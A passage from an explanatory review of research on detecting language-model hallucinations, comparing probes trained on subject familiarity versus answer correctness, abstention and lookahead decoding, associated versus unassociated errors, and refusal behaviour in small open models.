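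$$\frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, or 100 as a percentage.

For example, four biographies might have precisions of 90%, 65%, 25% and 20%. A perfect detector drops them from worst to best, so the average precision of those remaining goes from 50% to 60%, 77.5% and 90%. The mean of these four averages, a simple stand-in for the area, is 69.4%. A detector that wrongly drops the 65% biography first but ranks the others correctly gives averages of 50%, 45%, 57.5% and 90%, with a mean of 60.6%. With random dropping the expected mean is 50%, so this detector scores $(60.6 - 50)/(69.4 - 50)$, or about 55%.

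The table also includes two methods that need finished text. One uses the lowest probability that Falcon gave to any token it wrote. The other, SelfCheckGPT (2023), has the model write several more replies to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the original.

| | Whole biographies | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity labels | 48.1 (before writing) | 23.1 |
| Correctness labels | 44.2 (before writing) | 37.5 |
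| Lowest token probability | 36.3 (after writing) | 10.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.6 (after writing) | 48.8 |

Before the model started writing, the familiarity detector did 3.9 points better than the correctness detector and came close to SelfCheckGPT. Li and colleagues gave no margins of error, and with 183 biographies that lead could easily be due to chance. But removing correctness from the training labels caused no visible loss, as the hypothesis predicted.

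The familiarity and correctness detectors also ranked people similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Their correlations with SelfCheckGPT were only 0.31 and 0.37. Any two detectors that predict accuracy will agree to some extent, but if accuracy were all they had in common, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with accuracy. The scores of 0.48 and 0.44 aren't correlations, but treating them as if they were gives a product of about 0.21. This is well below 0.63, so the two detectors seem to share something beyond accuracy.

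The two detectors could share a signal other than familiarity, because they read the same hidden state, learned from the same questions, and used the same kind of network. Both might respond to how common a name is or, like KEEN, to the kind of person it suggests. *Inside-Out* (2025) suggests, but did not test, that a probe trained on correctness may learn to recognise whether the model knows an answer at all instead of judging the particular answer it gave, because a model's answers are mostly right when it knows the answer. That is close to familiarity, but a model can be familiar with a subject and still not know the answer to a given question.

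Li and colleagues didn't report whether the correctness detector could still separate accurate biographies from inaccurate ones among people with equal corpus counts. If it could, it would have to be using something other than familiarity. They didn't report a comparison of two correctness detectors trained from different random starting points, which would show how far noise pulls the correlation of 0.63 below 1. They also didn't report how well corpus counts alone, without hidden states, predict accuracy, although a later paper, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), uses counts of short phrases directly as inputs to a detector.

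### Why correctness labels work better during writing

A detector used before the model writes can judge only the subject, as KEEN does, while one used during writing has to judge a particular sentence. During writing, the detector trained on correctness labels scored 37.5 and the one trained on familiarity labels scored 23.1, the reverse of their order before writing.

Li and colleagues concluded that hidden states also contain information about individual statements that familiarity doesn't capture, and they give distractors as an example. A distractor may be a city that often appears near a singer's name in the training data, which the model wrongly gives as her birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that such errors occur mainly on popular subjects, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) attributes errors to the relative strength of competing associations rather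 than to rarity alone.

Familiarity with the subject is also the same for every sentence in a biography, so it doesn't help much in telling true sentences from false ones.

The training sentences may also explain part of the reversal. Only the correctness detector was trained on Falcon's wrong answers, so the two detectors differed in more than their labels. A fairer comparison would have trained both on the same sentences, with the count for each sentence based on the answer it contained. Despite this disadvantage, the familiarity detector scored more than twice as high as the lowest token probability. Familiarity therefore seems to provide some of the information a detector needs to find false sentences, but probably not most of it.

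### Using the detectors while the model writes

Li and colleagues then built the detectors into the writing process. They used the familiarity detector before writing and the correctness detector during writing, since each had done better at that stage. The method works as follows:

1. The familiarity detector scores the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If the score is below a threshold, the system declines to write the biography.
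2. Otherwise, the model begins to write. At each step, the system calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$, which is high when several tokens are about equally probable. If $H$ is below a second threshold, the model continues as usual.
3. If $H$ is above that threshold, the system takes the three most probable tokens and has the model extend each one until it has a branch of eight tokens or reaches the end of the sentence.
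4. The correctness detector gives each branch $k$ a score $c_k$, based on the hidden state at its last token. The system vetoes every branch whose score is too low.
5. For the remaining branches, the system calculates $s_k \times c_k^{\alpha}$, where $s_k$ is the model's own score for the first token of the branch and $\alpha$ controls how much the detector counts. It writes the first token of the branch with the highest result. If it has vetoed all three, it writes a full stop.

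In a sentence about King Charles's birth, "Palace" is almost certain to follow "Buckingham", so there is no reason to check that word for an error. High entropy alone doesn't indicate an error, because it may only mean that the text could turn to any of several topics next.

Suppose the model gives three tokens scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detector gives their branches 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a veto threshold of 0.3 and $\alpha = 1$, the system rejects the first token because its branch score is below the threshold. The other two get combined scores of 0.15 and 0.18, so the system writes the third token, which had the model's lowest score.

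Forcing a full stop can leave a sentence unfinished. For example, a biography of the journalist David Galloway ended with the statement that he had been writing professionally "for over 10 years and has."

On the 183 biographies, which the researchers also used to set the thresholds, checking every step rather than only the uncertain ones cut the share of prompts answered from 48.6% to 16.4%. The detector is noisy, so each extra check may wrongly reject a true statement.

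### How much of the gain comes from declining

The final test used the other 500 people in the FActScore data. The table gives results for Falcon with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and for several alternatives. Beam search keeps several drafts (here four) as it writes and chooses the most probable one.

| | Precision | Facts per biography | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
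| Ordinary decoding | 25.4% | 15.2 | 100% |
| Beam search | 29.9% | 11.7 | 94.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 32.6% | 15.3 | 66.9% |
| Abstention only | 30.3% | 15.1 | 71.7% |
| Lookahead only | 30.9% | 14.0 | 75.4% |
| Abstention and lookahead | 36.0% | 14.4 | 56.3% |
| Both, using only familiarity labels | 33.6% | 12.5 | 57.3% |

The full method raised precision by 10.6 percentage points, but it answered only 56.3% of the prompts. Abstention alone accounts for 4.9 of those points, since it removes some biographies and leaves the others unchanged. If $x$ is the average precision of the biographies it removed, then

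$$25.4 = 0.717 \times 30.3 + 0.283\,x$$

which gives $x \approx 13\%$. The familiarity detector was therefore declining to write biographies that would have been much worse than average.

Adding the lookahead raised precision by another 5.7 points, but the share of prompts answered also fell by another 15.4 points. Li and colleagues counted a reply of fewer than 16 words as a refusal, so vetoes that ended a biography early could remove it from the average. They did not report how accurate Falcon's ordinary biographies of those people were. If those biographies also had an average precision of 13%, leaving them out would by itself raise precision to

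$$\frac{0.717 \times 30.3 - 0.154 \times 13.0}{0.563} \approx 35.0\%$$

Only one point of the gain would then come from more accurate writing. If the vetoed biographies were as accurate as the others, all 5.7 points would. The vetoes probably removed worse biographies than average, so more accurate writing likely accounts for between one and 5.7 points.

The lookahead seems to help mostly by blocking statements rather than by steering the model towards true ones. When the researchers removed the veto but kept the rescoring, precision on the 183 biographies fell from 33.7% to 25.3%, slightly below the 26.7% for beam search. Part of that fall may be due to length, since the biographies grew from 14.8 to 19.7 facts.

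The version that used only familiarity labels is the most relevant to the hypothesis. With both stages, its precision was 33.6%, compared with 36.0% for the full method, at almost the same response rate. But its biographies were shorter, which tends to raise precision. With lookahead alone, its results were similar to those of beam search, with a precision of 30.8%, 10.5 facts per biography and a response rate of 94.2%. So familiarity seems useful for deciding whom to write about, but there is less evidence that it helps a model choose what to write.

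Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3.9 supported and 11.3 unsupported facts per prompt for ordinary decoding, and roughly 2.9 and 5.2 for the full method, counting each refusal as zero facts. The full method removed more than half of the unsupported facts and about a quarter of the supported ones, which is an improvement for a reader who cares mainly about avoiding errors. Still, nearly two thirds of the facts in the remaining biographies were unsupported.

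### The claim of a 2.5-fold improvement

The paper's headline claim is that the method improves the quality of biographies by up to 2.5 times. This refers to an index that Li and colleagues designed themselves:

$$\text{GQI}_\gamma = \frac{\sum_d (f_d - \gamma)\, n_d}{|D|\sqrt{r}}$$

For each biography $d$, $f_d$ is the precision and $n_d$ is the number of facts. $|D|$ is the number of prompts, and $r$ is the share answered. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.2, so a biography with precision below 20% counts as worse than no biography. Dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ partly offsets the effect of declining to answer on a system's score.

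The index rose from 0.68 with ordinary decoding to 1.69 with the full method, but the ratio between the two scores depends heavily on $\gamma$. Recalculating from the published averages with $\gamma = 0$ gives about 3.7 and 3.9, an improvement of only 4%. With $\gamma = 0.25$, ordinary decoding has a slightly negative score, so the ratio is meaningless. The researchers acknowledge that the index reflects their own view of what makes a reply valuable, and they report its components separately.

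Their claim about efficiency is better supported. Counting tokens that the model only reads as half, SelfCheckGPT processed 298.5 tokens for each fact in the final biographies, and the full method processed 47.1. Abstention alone needed 7.9, almost the same as the 7.8 for ordinary decoding. These figures exclude the one-off computation for the familiarity labels, which included 6,000 GPU hours to identify the entities in RefinedWeb.

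### Other models and later tests

Li and colleagues also tested the method on Flan-UL2, an older open model. The full method raised precision from 21.6% to 32.1%, and the model answered 46.1% of prompts. With abstention alone, precision reached 29.0% and the model answered 57.3% of prompts. Abstention alone also scored slightly higher on the quality index than the full method (0.61 against 0.59).

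In this test, the detectors still used Falcon's hidden states, even though Flan-UL2 wrote the biographies. Falcon's familiarity with a person therefore helped to predict another model's errors, probably because both models were trained on large collections of web text that cover many of the same people well or badly. This fits the idea that the detectors track how well documented a person is. It gives little support to the idea that they detect a model's internal assessment of whether its own statements are true.

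Both models were weak by the standards of 2024. When three quarters of a model's facts are unsupported, a detector can find many of the errors by identifying people the model has learned almost nothing about. A stronger model makes a larger share of its errors in the details of otherwise accurate biographies, where familiarity with the subject should help less.

Li and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They promised to release their code, but neither the code nor an independent replication seems to have appeared. Other researchers have continued to work on related detectors. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, reports that hidden states predict factuality well in long texts.

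Newer evidence supports the first part of the hypothesis, that hidden states contain a measure of familiarity. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. Error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. In open models, hidden states from before the answer also contained information about how widely cited a paper was. Citations are a proxy for exposure, but highly cited papers generally appeared more often in the two large training corpora the researchers checked.

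Brzezinka came closer to repeating the test of familiarity labels. He trained his probes to separate famous Polish names from invented ones, using no information about whether a model's answers were correct. He then tested whether the probes could predict which real people and cities a model would get wrong in a one-sentence description. The AUROC was 0.76 for Bielik 11B, 0.72 for PLLuM 12B (another model adapted to Polish) and 0.91 for Qwen3 14B. The Qwen3 figure is very uncertain because the model was mostly correct about only seven of the 240 names. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.41, but the judge had usually counted its refusals as correct answers, so that score is weak evidence about the probe.

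Fame could have explained these results, since it affects both a name's familiarity and a model's accuracy. But the probes still helped to predict errors in Bielik and Qwen3 after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the type of subject, which makes it less likely that they were merely a substitute for page views. He did not compare them with probes of the same kind trained on correctness, so the evidence that correctness detectors rely on familiarity still comes mainly from the experiment with Falcon 7B.

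## Where familiarity and truth come apart

A model can be very familiar with a person and still write something false about them. Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" in a great many texts, because he worked, taught and began his political career there. A model that has learned this association may use it in a true sentence about his career, or may wrongly write that he was born in Chicago (he was born in Honolulu). In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, researchers use this example to argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about a subject, whether or not the result is true. (Their example of a true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is also false. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

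They call the error about Obama's birthplace an associated hallucination, a false statement that the model produces through a strong learned association with the subject. In an unassociated hallucination, the model relies on little or nothing it has learned about the subject, as in their example of a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. If hidden states show only whether the model is using what it has learned about the subject, a detector that reads them should catch the error about Johnston and miss the one about Obama.

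### Sorting errors by blocking attention

The researchers had two open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They asked only for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because these facts have a single correct answer and are harder than a nationality to guess from a name. Llama got 3,506 of the 12,293 questions right, or 29%.

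To sort the 8,787 wrong answers, they ran the model again with attention to the name blocked, much as Geva and colleagues had done for correct answers. If the model's prediction hardly changes, it can't have depended much on the name. The researchers measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before blocking, $P$, with those after it, $Q$:

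$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. If a model gives three possible first names for somebody's father probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and blocking changes these to 20%, 40% and 40%, the divergence is 0.19. If blocking only changes them from 40%, 30% and 30% to 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, the divergence is about 0.001.

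An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. By this rule, 1,406 of Llama's errors (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The 16% is a rough figure for two reasons. The cut-off is fairly high, since many correct answers presumably fall below their own average, so some errors that depended moderately on the name were counted as unassociated. A prediction can also depend on a name when the model has learned nothing about the person. For example, an Italian-sounding name may lead it to guess an Italian name for the father, and blocking would change that guess too.

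### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers then compared the hidden states at the last token of each question. In the early layers, the states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25 of Llama's 32, the similarity among questions the model answered correctly had fallen to about 0.2, because each state contained information about a different person. It had also fallen to about 0.2 for associated errors, but was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, perhaps because those states contained more information about the questions' shared wording.

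Some of this follows from the way the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as unassociated when little information from the name reached the end of the question, so the hidden state there was bound to contain little about the person. They acknowledge this for the attention results and offer another experiment, in which they corrupted the name's hidden states directly, as an independent check. But corrupting those states interrupts the same flow of information, so the check doesn't seem very independent.

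The overlap between associated errors and correct answers is more informative, because the sorting didn't rule out a separate sign in the hidden states that an answer was false. To look for one, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 more of each. The table gives the AUROCs for these probes on Llama and for three detectors that don't read hidden states or attention.

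| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token, final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method detected unassociated errors fairly well and associated errors badly. Results for Mistral were similar, with the best probe scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Asking the same question several times didn't help much either, presumably because a model with a strong wrong association tends to repeat its wrong answer.

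The page-view score of 0.48 also means that the people in the associated errors were about as popular as those in the correct answers, so this comparison holds popularity roughly constant, unlike the experiment with Falcon. The best probe still scored 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond the subject's popularity. It isn't clear what that information is. The probe may have detected that the model was less familiar with the particular fact. For example, a politician's name may appear a million times in the training data and the name of the politician's father only twice.

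The probes also seem to have been run on the question, before the model wrote its answer. Signs of an error might appear only after it has written the wrong name. The result therefore applies most directly to detectors that run before the model writes, such as KEEN, and less directly to those that run on a finished claim.

A good overall AUROC can hide a complete failure on associated errors. If a share $w$ of the errors are associated, a single detector's AUROC over all of them is

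$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{assoc}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{unassoc}}$$

where the two $A$ terms are its AUROCs on each kind. With $w = 0.16$, a detector that only guesses on associated errors (0.5) and scores 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.86. The researchers recommend reporting the two kinds separately, which seems right. They also found that the kinds interfere with each other in training. Llama's probes scored about 0.9 on unassociated errors when trained on those alone, but about 0.8 when the training data mixed both kinds.

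### Errors about popular people

The mix of errors changes greatly with the subject's popularity. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%.

Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. They also rose roughly in proportion to correct answers. Among correct answers and associated errors combined, about 17% were wrong in the least popular group and 21% in the most popular one. (The 17% is imprecise because it is calculated from a rounded 1%.) Popularity seems to make the model much more likely to recall something about a person, but there is no sign here that it makes what the model recalls more reliable.

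Even so, in the most popular group, unassociated errors outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one, so a familiarity detector would have found many of the errors there. The researchers suggest that associated errors may be a substantial share of what users see, since people mostly ask about popular subjects. That is plausible, but a small model's answers about parents and spouses are weak evidence for it.

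They did not test biographies, which probably give a model more chances to make errors based on association. A biography names schools, employers, cities and colleagues, and a famous person has real links to many of each. Pythia's statement that George Washington studied at the College of William and Mary looks like an error of this kind. The college issued his surveyor's licence and later made him its chancellor, so the two names often appear together.

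### Recognising an athlete and describing one

If familiarity and accuracy are different things, one might improve without the other. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a July 2026 preprint by Brzezinka, compares them in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model "Who is…? Answer in one sentence" about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones, and 42 invented ones.

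Besides a trained probe, he used measures of familiarity that need no training. One of them describes how concentrated the activity is within a layer. If $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ in the layer's small network, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is a measure borrowed from physics. It is 1 if one unit accounts for all the activity, and 0.25 if four units are equally active and the rest are inactive. The other measure is the entropy of the same $p_i$.

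The better of these two measures separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 in every model, and the probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. Each figure comes from the best layer, which inflates it, but when Brzezinka shuffled the labels and chose the best layer again, scores rarely exceeded about 0.74. Famous athletes were also easy to tell from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00), so the odd spelling of invented names can't be the main reason for the separation.

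Accuracy was far lower in the smaller models. Each model answered five times about each famous athlete, and another language model judged the answers. The number of athletes with all five answers correct was 0, 2, 10 and 19, from the smallest model to the largest. Under more lenient marking, which tolerated harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

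With 42 athletes, the figure of 19 (45%) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 60%. The rise from 0 to 19 is too large to be chance, but the numbers in between are less certain. Requiring five correct answers also makes the differences between models look bigger. If a model's answers were independent and equally likely to be right for every athlete, the lenient results would mean that the smallest model answered correctly about 68% of the time and the largest about 95%. A one-sentence answer contains only a few facts, so these results don't measure how accurate a long biography would be.

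Telling a celebrity from an invented name is so easy that even the smallest model's hidden states separated the two almost perfectly. As Brzezinka acknowledges, a larger model could be much more familiar with an athlete's medals and clubs without this showing up in the measure. The data therefore don't quite support the conclusion that familiarity stays flat as models grow while accuracy rises. They do show that recognising a name isn't enough to write an accurate biography, because under the strict marking the smallest model described none of the famous athletes reliably.

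He also tried to predict which of the famous athletes a model would describe wrongly, but the results were inconsistent. A probe scored 0.93 for the largest model, but only nine of the 42 athletes were in the group with errors. The two groups were most even for the smallest model, at 23 and 19, and its probe scored 0.58, below the 0.68 it scored with shuffled labels. The sample is too small to show whether the hidden states encoded correctness.

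### Finding errors inside long texts

Some probes do find errors inside long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe that scores every token as the model writes. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to mark each name, date, place and citation in long answers by five open models as supported or not. The prompts covered medicine, law, science and other topics, and included 500 biography requests from the FActScore work.

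The probe takes each token's hidden state from a layer near the end of the model and turns it into a score between 0 and 1, as KEEN's does. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" the last digits may be the only part that is wrong.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87. The best uncertainty-based method, which samples several continuations and checks whether they mean the same thing, scored 0.71. A second version of the probe, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, scored 0.90. Since those additions change the hidden states, 0.87 is the better guide to what the original model's states contain. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the simpler probe catches 65% of the unsupported ones and the second version catches 72%.

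The same probes worked on mathematics, although their training data contained no mathematical problems. For the 70B model, the simpler probe separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.86. Familiarity with people and places can't explain this result. However, Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Harder problems tend to have both longer solutions and more wrong answers, and longer solutions have more chances for a high score, so part of the result may come from length.

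Han and colleagues had one model split a long text into separate claims. They then fed each claim on its own into Llama or another open model, and a probe used the hidden state at the claim's last token to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. The probe gave the false claim "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences" a 48% chance of being true.

They trained the probes on texts about many topics and tested them on biographies of 30 people from the FActScore data. AUROC rose with model size, from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B. These scores are well below those reported by Obeso and colleagues, though the two studies used different texts and labels and scored different units.

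Han and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it wrote biographies. They fixed five entries at values from the extreme end of the range for supported claims, and precision rose from 59.9% to 66.4%. This suggests that the entries affect what the model writes. But the test covered only ten people, and pushing the model towards familiar, often-repeated facts would also raise precision.

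Such probes may not have found a general sign of truth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that much of the earlier evidence came from artificial sets of true and false sentences. They drew more plausible sentences from tables of data and built others from models' own answers to questions. In two open models, the earlier findings held up only partly, and the results were hard to extend to statements the models had generated. A probe can flag a false sentence that nobody would write just because it is strange, but a plausible error in a biography isn't strange.

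### How much familiarity with the person could explain

The results for long texts are only limited evidence that probes detect more than familiarity, even though the subject of a biography is the same in every sentence. Neither Han and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues report results separately for well-known and little-known subjects, or control for popularity in some other way. Both also pool claims or details from many texts, which can strongly affect an AUROC.

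An AUROC compares every false claim with every true one. If biography $i$ has $t_i$ true and $f_i$ false claims, the share of these pairs in which both claims come from the same biography is

$$\frac{\sum_i t_i f_i}{\left(\sum_i t_i\right)\left(\sum_i f_i\right)}$$

With 30 biographies that all have the same numbers of true and false claims, 1/30 of the true-false pairs, or about 3%, compare claims about the same person. The other 97% compare claims about different people. A probe can rank most of those pairs correctly just by giving lower scores to everything about obscure people.

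Suppose half of the biographies have a precision of 80% and the other half 30%, and all are equally long. The average is 55%, close to the 54% that Han and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Now take a detector that can tell which half a biography belongs to and nothing else. Seven ninths of the false claims come from the less accurate half, and eight elevenths of the true claims come from the more accurate half. Counting ties as half, the detector's AUROC is

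$$\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{11} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{3}{11} + \frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{11}\right) \approx 0.75$$

The actual probe for that model scored 0.74. Familiarity with the person could produce a score this high without any information about individual claims. This doesn't prove that the probe measured only how well known each person was, and the real spread in precision among the 30 people may have been smaller.

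The 0.87 from Obeso and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Even if precision were 90% in half of the texts and 20% in the other half, the same calculation would give only 0.85, and a gap that wide seems unlikely when most of the questions are about well-documented topics. So their probe probably uses information about the individual name or date.

Part of that information could be the detail's position in the biography. Later statements in a biography are less accurate than earlier ones, and a token's hidden state in a long text can show how much text precedes it. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by running their probe on each claim in isolation.

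### Familiarity with each detail

A probe that separates true from false details within one biography could still be detecting how familiar the model is with each pair of person and detail. A model that has often seen Marie Curie's name next to "Sorbonne" may register that pair as familiar. If it writes that she won a prize that never appears near her name in the training data, that pair would be unfamiliar. Since most of what people write about Curie is true, familiar pairs will usually be true as well.

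Several results fit this explanation. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe in one model could detect errors in another model's text, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. The reading model didn't write the text, so its hidden states can't show whether the other model was guessing, only how the text fits with what the reading model has learned. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller one never learned, so the smaller model can't tell them from inventions.

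Han and colleagues tested their probes on the human-checked biographies from 2023. Probes on four open models scored 0.61 to 0.73 on text by InstructGPT, but only 0.55 to 0.63 on text by PerplexityAI, which searched the web before it wrote. A search engine can supply true facts about obscure people that few models have learned. Probes that detect familiarity rather than truth would wrongly flag these facts as false, which could explain the lower scores. But search-based text also contains different kinds of mistakes, which may also have lowered the scores.

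Obeso and colleagues may even have trained their probes to detect familiarity through the way they labelled the data. They instructed Claude to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to mark any detail it couldn't confirm "Insufficient Information", then counted those details as hallucinations. A true but obscure detail could therefore get the same label as an invented one, and a probe that flagged it as false because it was unfamiliar would be scored as correct. In a check with altered Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 81% of the planted errors but also rejected 16% of the unaltered details.

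Associated errors, which connect real names or dates incorrectly, are also a problem for a detector that looks for invented ones. For example, both names in "Obama was born in Chicago" are real, but Obama wasn't born there. Obeso and colleagues list such errors as the main limit of their approach. Their instructions asked Claude to check whether a detail was correct in its sentence, so the data include some of these errors, but the published AUROCs don't show how well the probes detected them.

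### Tests that could separate familiarity from truth

The simplest test would use data that both groups already have. Instead of pooling all the claims, researchers could calculate an AUROC $A_i$ within each biography and average the results, giving more weight to biographies with more pairs of true and false claims:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i t_i f_i A_i}{\sum_i t_i f_i}$$

A detector that uses only familiarity with the person would score 0.5. If Han and colleagues' probes still scored around 0.75, they would have to be detecting something about each claim. HALLUCANA found that correctness labels worked better than familiarity labels on single sentences, which hints at such information, but this result has the same problem because the sentences came from biographies of many people.

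To rule out familiarity with each detail, researchers would need a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 3. They could count how often a person's name appears near each detail, then compare true and false claims with equal counts. A stronger test would use pairs in which the false detail is the more familiar one. Suppose a singer was born in a small town that appears near her name 20 times in the corpus, but has lived since childhood in a city that appears near it 500 times. A detector of familiarity should give a higher score to the false claim that she was born in the city. Over many such pairs, its AUROC would fall below 0.5, while the AUROC of a detector that had information about truth would stay above 0.5.

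*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* comes closest to separating truth from familiarity in its comparison of associated errors with correct answers, where the best probe scored 0.69. But the two groups were matched only on the person's popularity, and that match was accidental. The model may still have seen the right parents and spouses near the person's name more often than the wrong ones.

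Even the test with the singer may not separate familiarity from truth. Nearly all of the 20 passages about the town may say that she was born there, while none of the 500 about the city do. A detector could then prefer the true claim because the model is familiar with the whole statement, including the relation between the two names. The difference between familiarity and truth is then small, because a model without search has learned which statements are true mostly from text that states them. False claims that many people repeat, such as the claim that Napoleon was unusually short, would still distinguish the two. The model will have seen that claim very often in training, sometimes as a fact and sometimes as a myth, so a probe that marked it as false would be responding to more than how often the words appear together.

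## Whether models hold back on unfamiliar people

A model's hidden states can show that a name is unfamiliar before the model writes anything about it, but this helps a reader only if the model then declines or writes less. Some models do this, while others answer nearly every question. Much of the difference seems to come from training after pre-training.

### Refusals and wrong answers in small models

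In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three open chat models 784 short factual questions. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. A language model sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Kazei then trained probes to predict the type of reply from the chat model's hidden state at the end of the question, before it wrote anything.

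Such a probe can succeed without detecting anything about what the model has learned. For example, models often decline questions that name a recent year, so a classifier that reads only the question can predict many refusals. Kazei therefore trained several classifiers on the text of the questions and measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded the best classifier's. The table gives these leads in percentage points. He did not report the PopQA and TriviaQA leads for Gemma.

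| | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer, Kazei's questions | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | 4.4 | – | 24.9 |
| Correct or not, TriviaQA | 9.6 | – | 21.3 |
| Share of PopQA questions declined | 1.7% | – | 62.9% |

Qwen declined 147 of Kazei's questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions and got 102 of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger), it confidently named another actor. Its refusals seem to depend on cues such as a recent year, so they wouldn't help someone asking about an obscure person who died in 1950.

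Qwen's hidden state was also little help in predicting wrong answers. On Kazei's own questions, the correctness probe beat the text classifiers by 3 points at most, and on the obscure ones it did 2.5 points worse. The hidden states of other tokens may contain more information. Kazei used only the last token of the prompt, while Gottesman and Geva used the last token of the name.

Llama had a stronger signal and declined far more often. A probe for refusals beat the text classifiers by 18 points on PopQA and 25 on TriviaQA. It led by only 2.2 points on the recent questions, probably because Llama declined 475 of the 487 that it failed to answer correctly, leaving few wrong answers to compare with the refusals. The probe for correctness kept most of its lead when Kazei left out the refusals (20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA), so it wasn't merely predicting whether Llama would decline.

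Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage in Llama 3's training in which Meta generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model but had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. The training stage is a plausible explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, and Kazei did not train one model with and without that stage.

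He also steered Qwen along a "refusal" direction at the end of the question, much as Ferrando and colleagues had steered Gemma. When the steering vector was nearly as large as the hidden state, 97% of the replies that had been wrong began with typical refusal words such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with those words, without steering, produced about the same share of refusals.

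Steering the model in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. Kazei concluded that the direction controls how the reply opens and has little effect on whether the model can produce the fact. The test used only 30 questions of each kind. Brzezinka likewise found that steering could suppress refusals as easily as cause them, and warned that developers can't rely on a model to keep refusing after such changes.

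The questions in Kazei's test were short, and some were faulty. An automated check of 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise. Such faults can't explain why Qwen attempted every obscure question, because a wrong reference answer can't turn a refusal into an attempt.

### How fine-tuning links familiarity to caution

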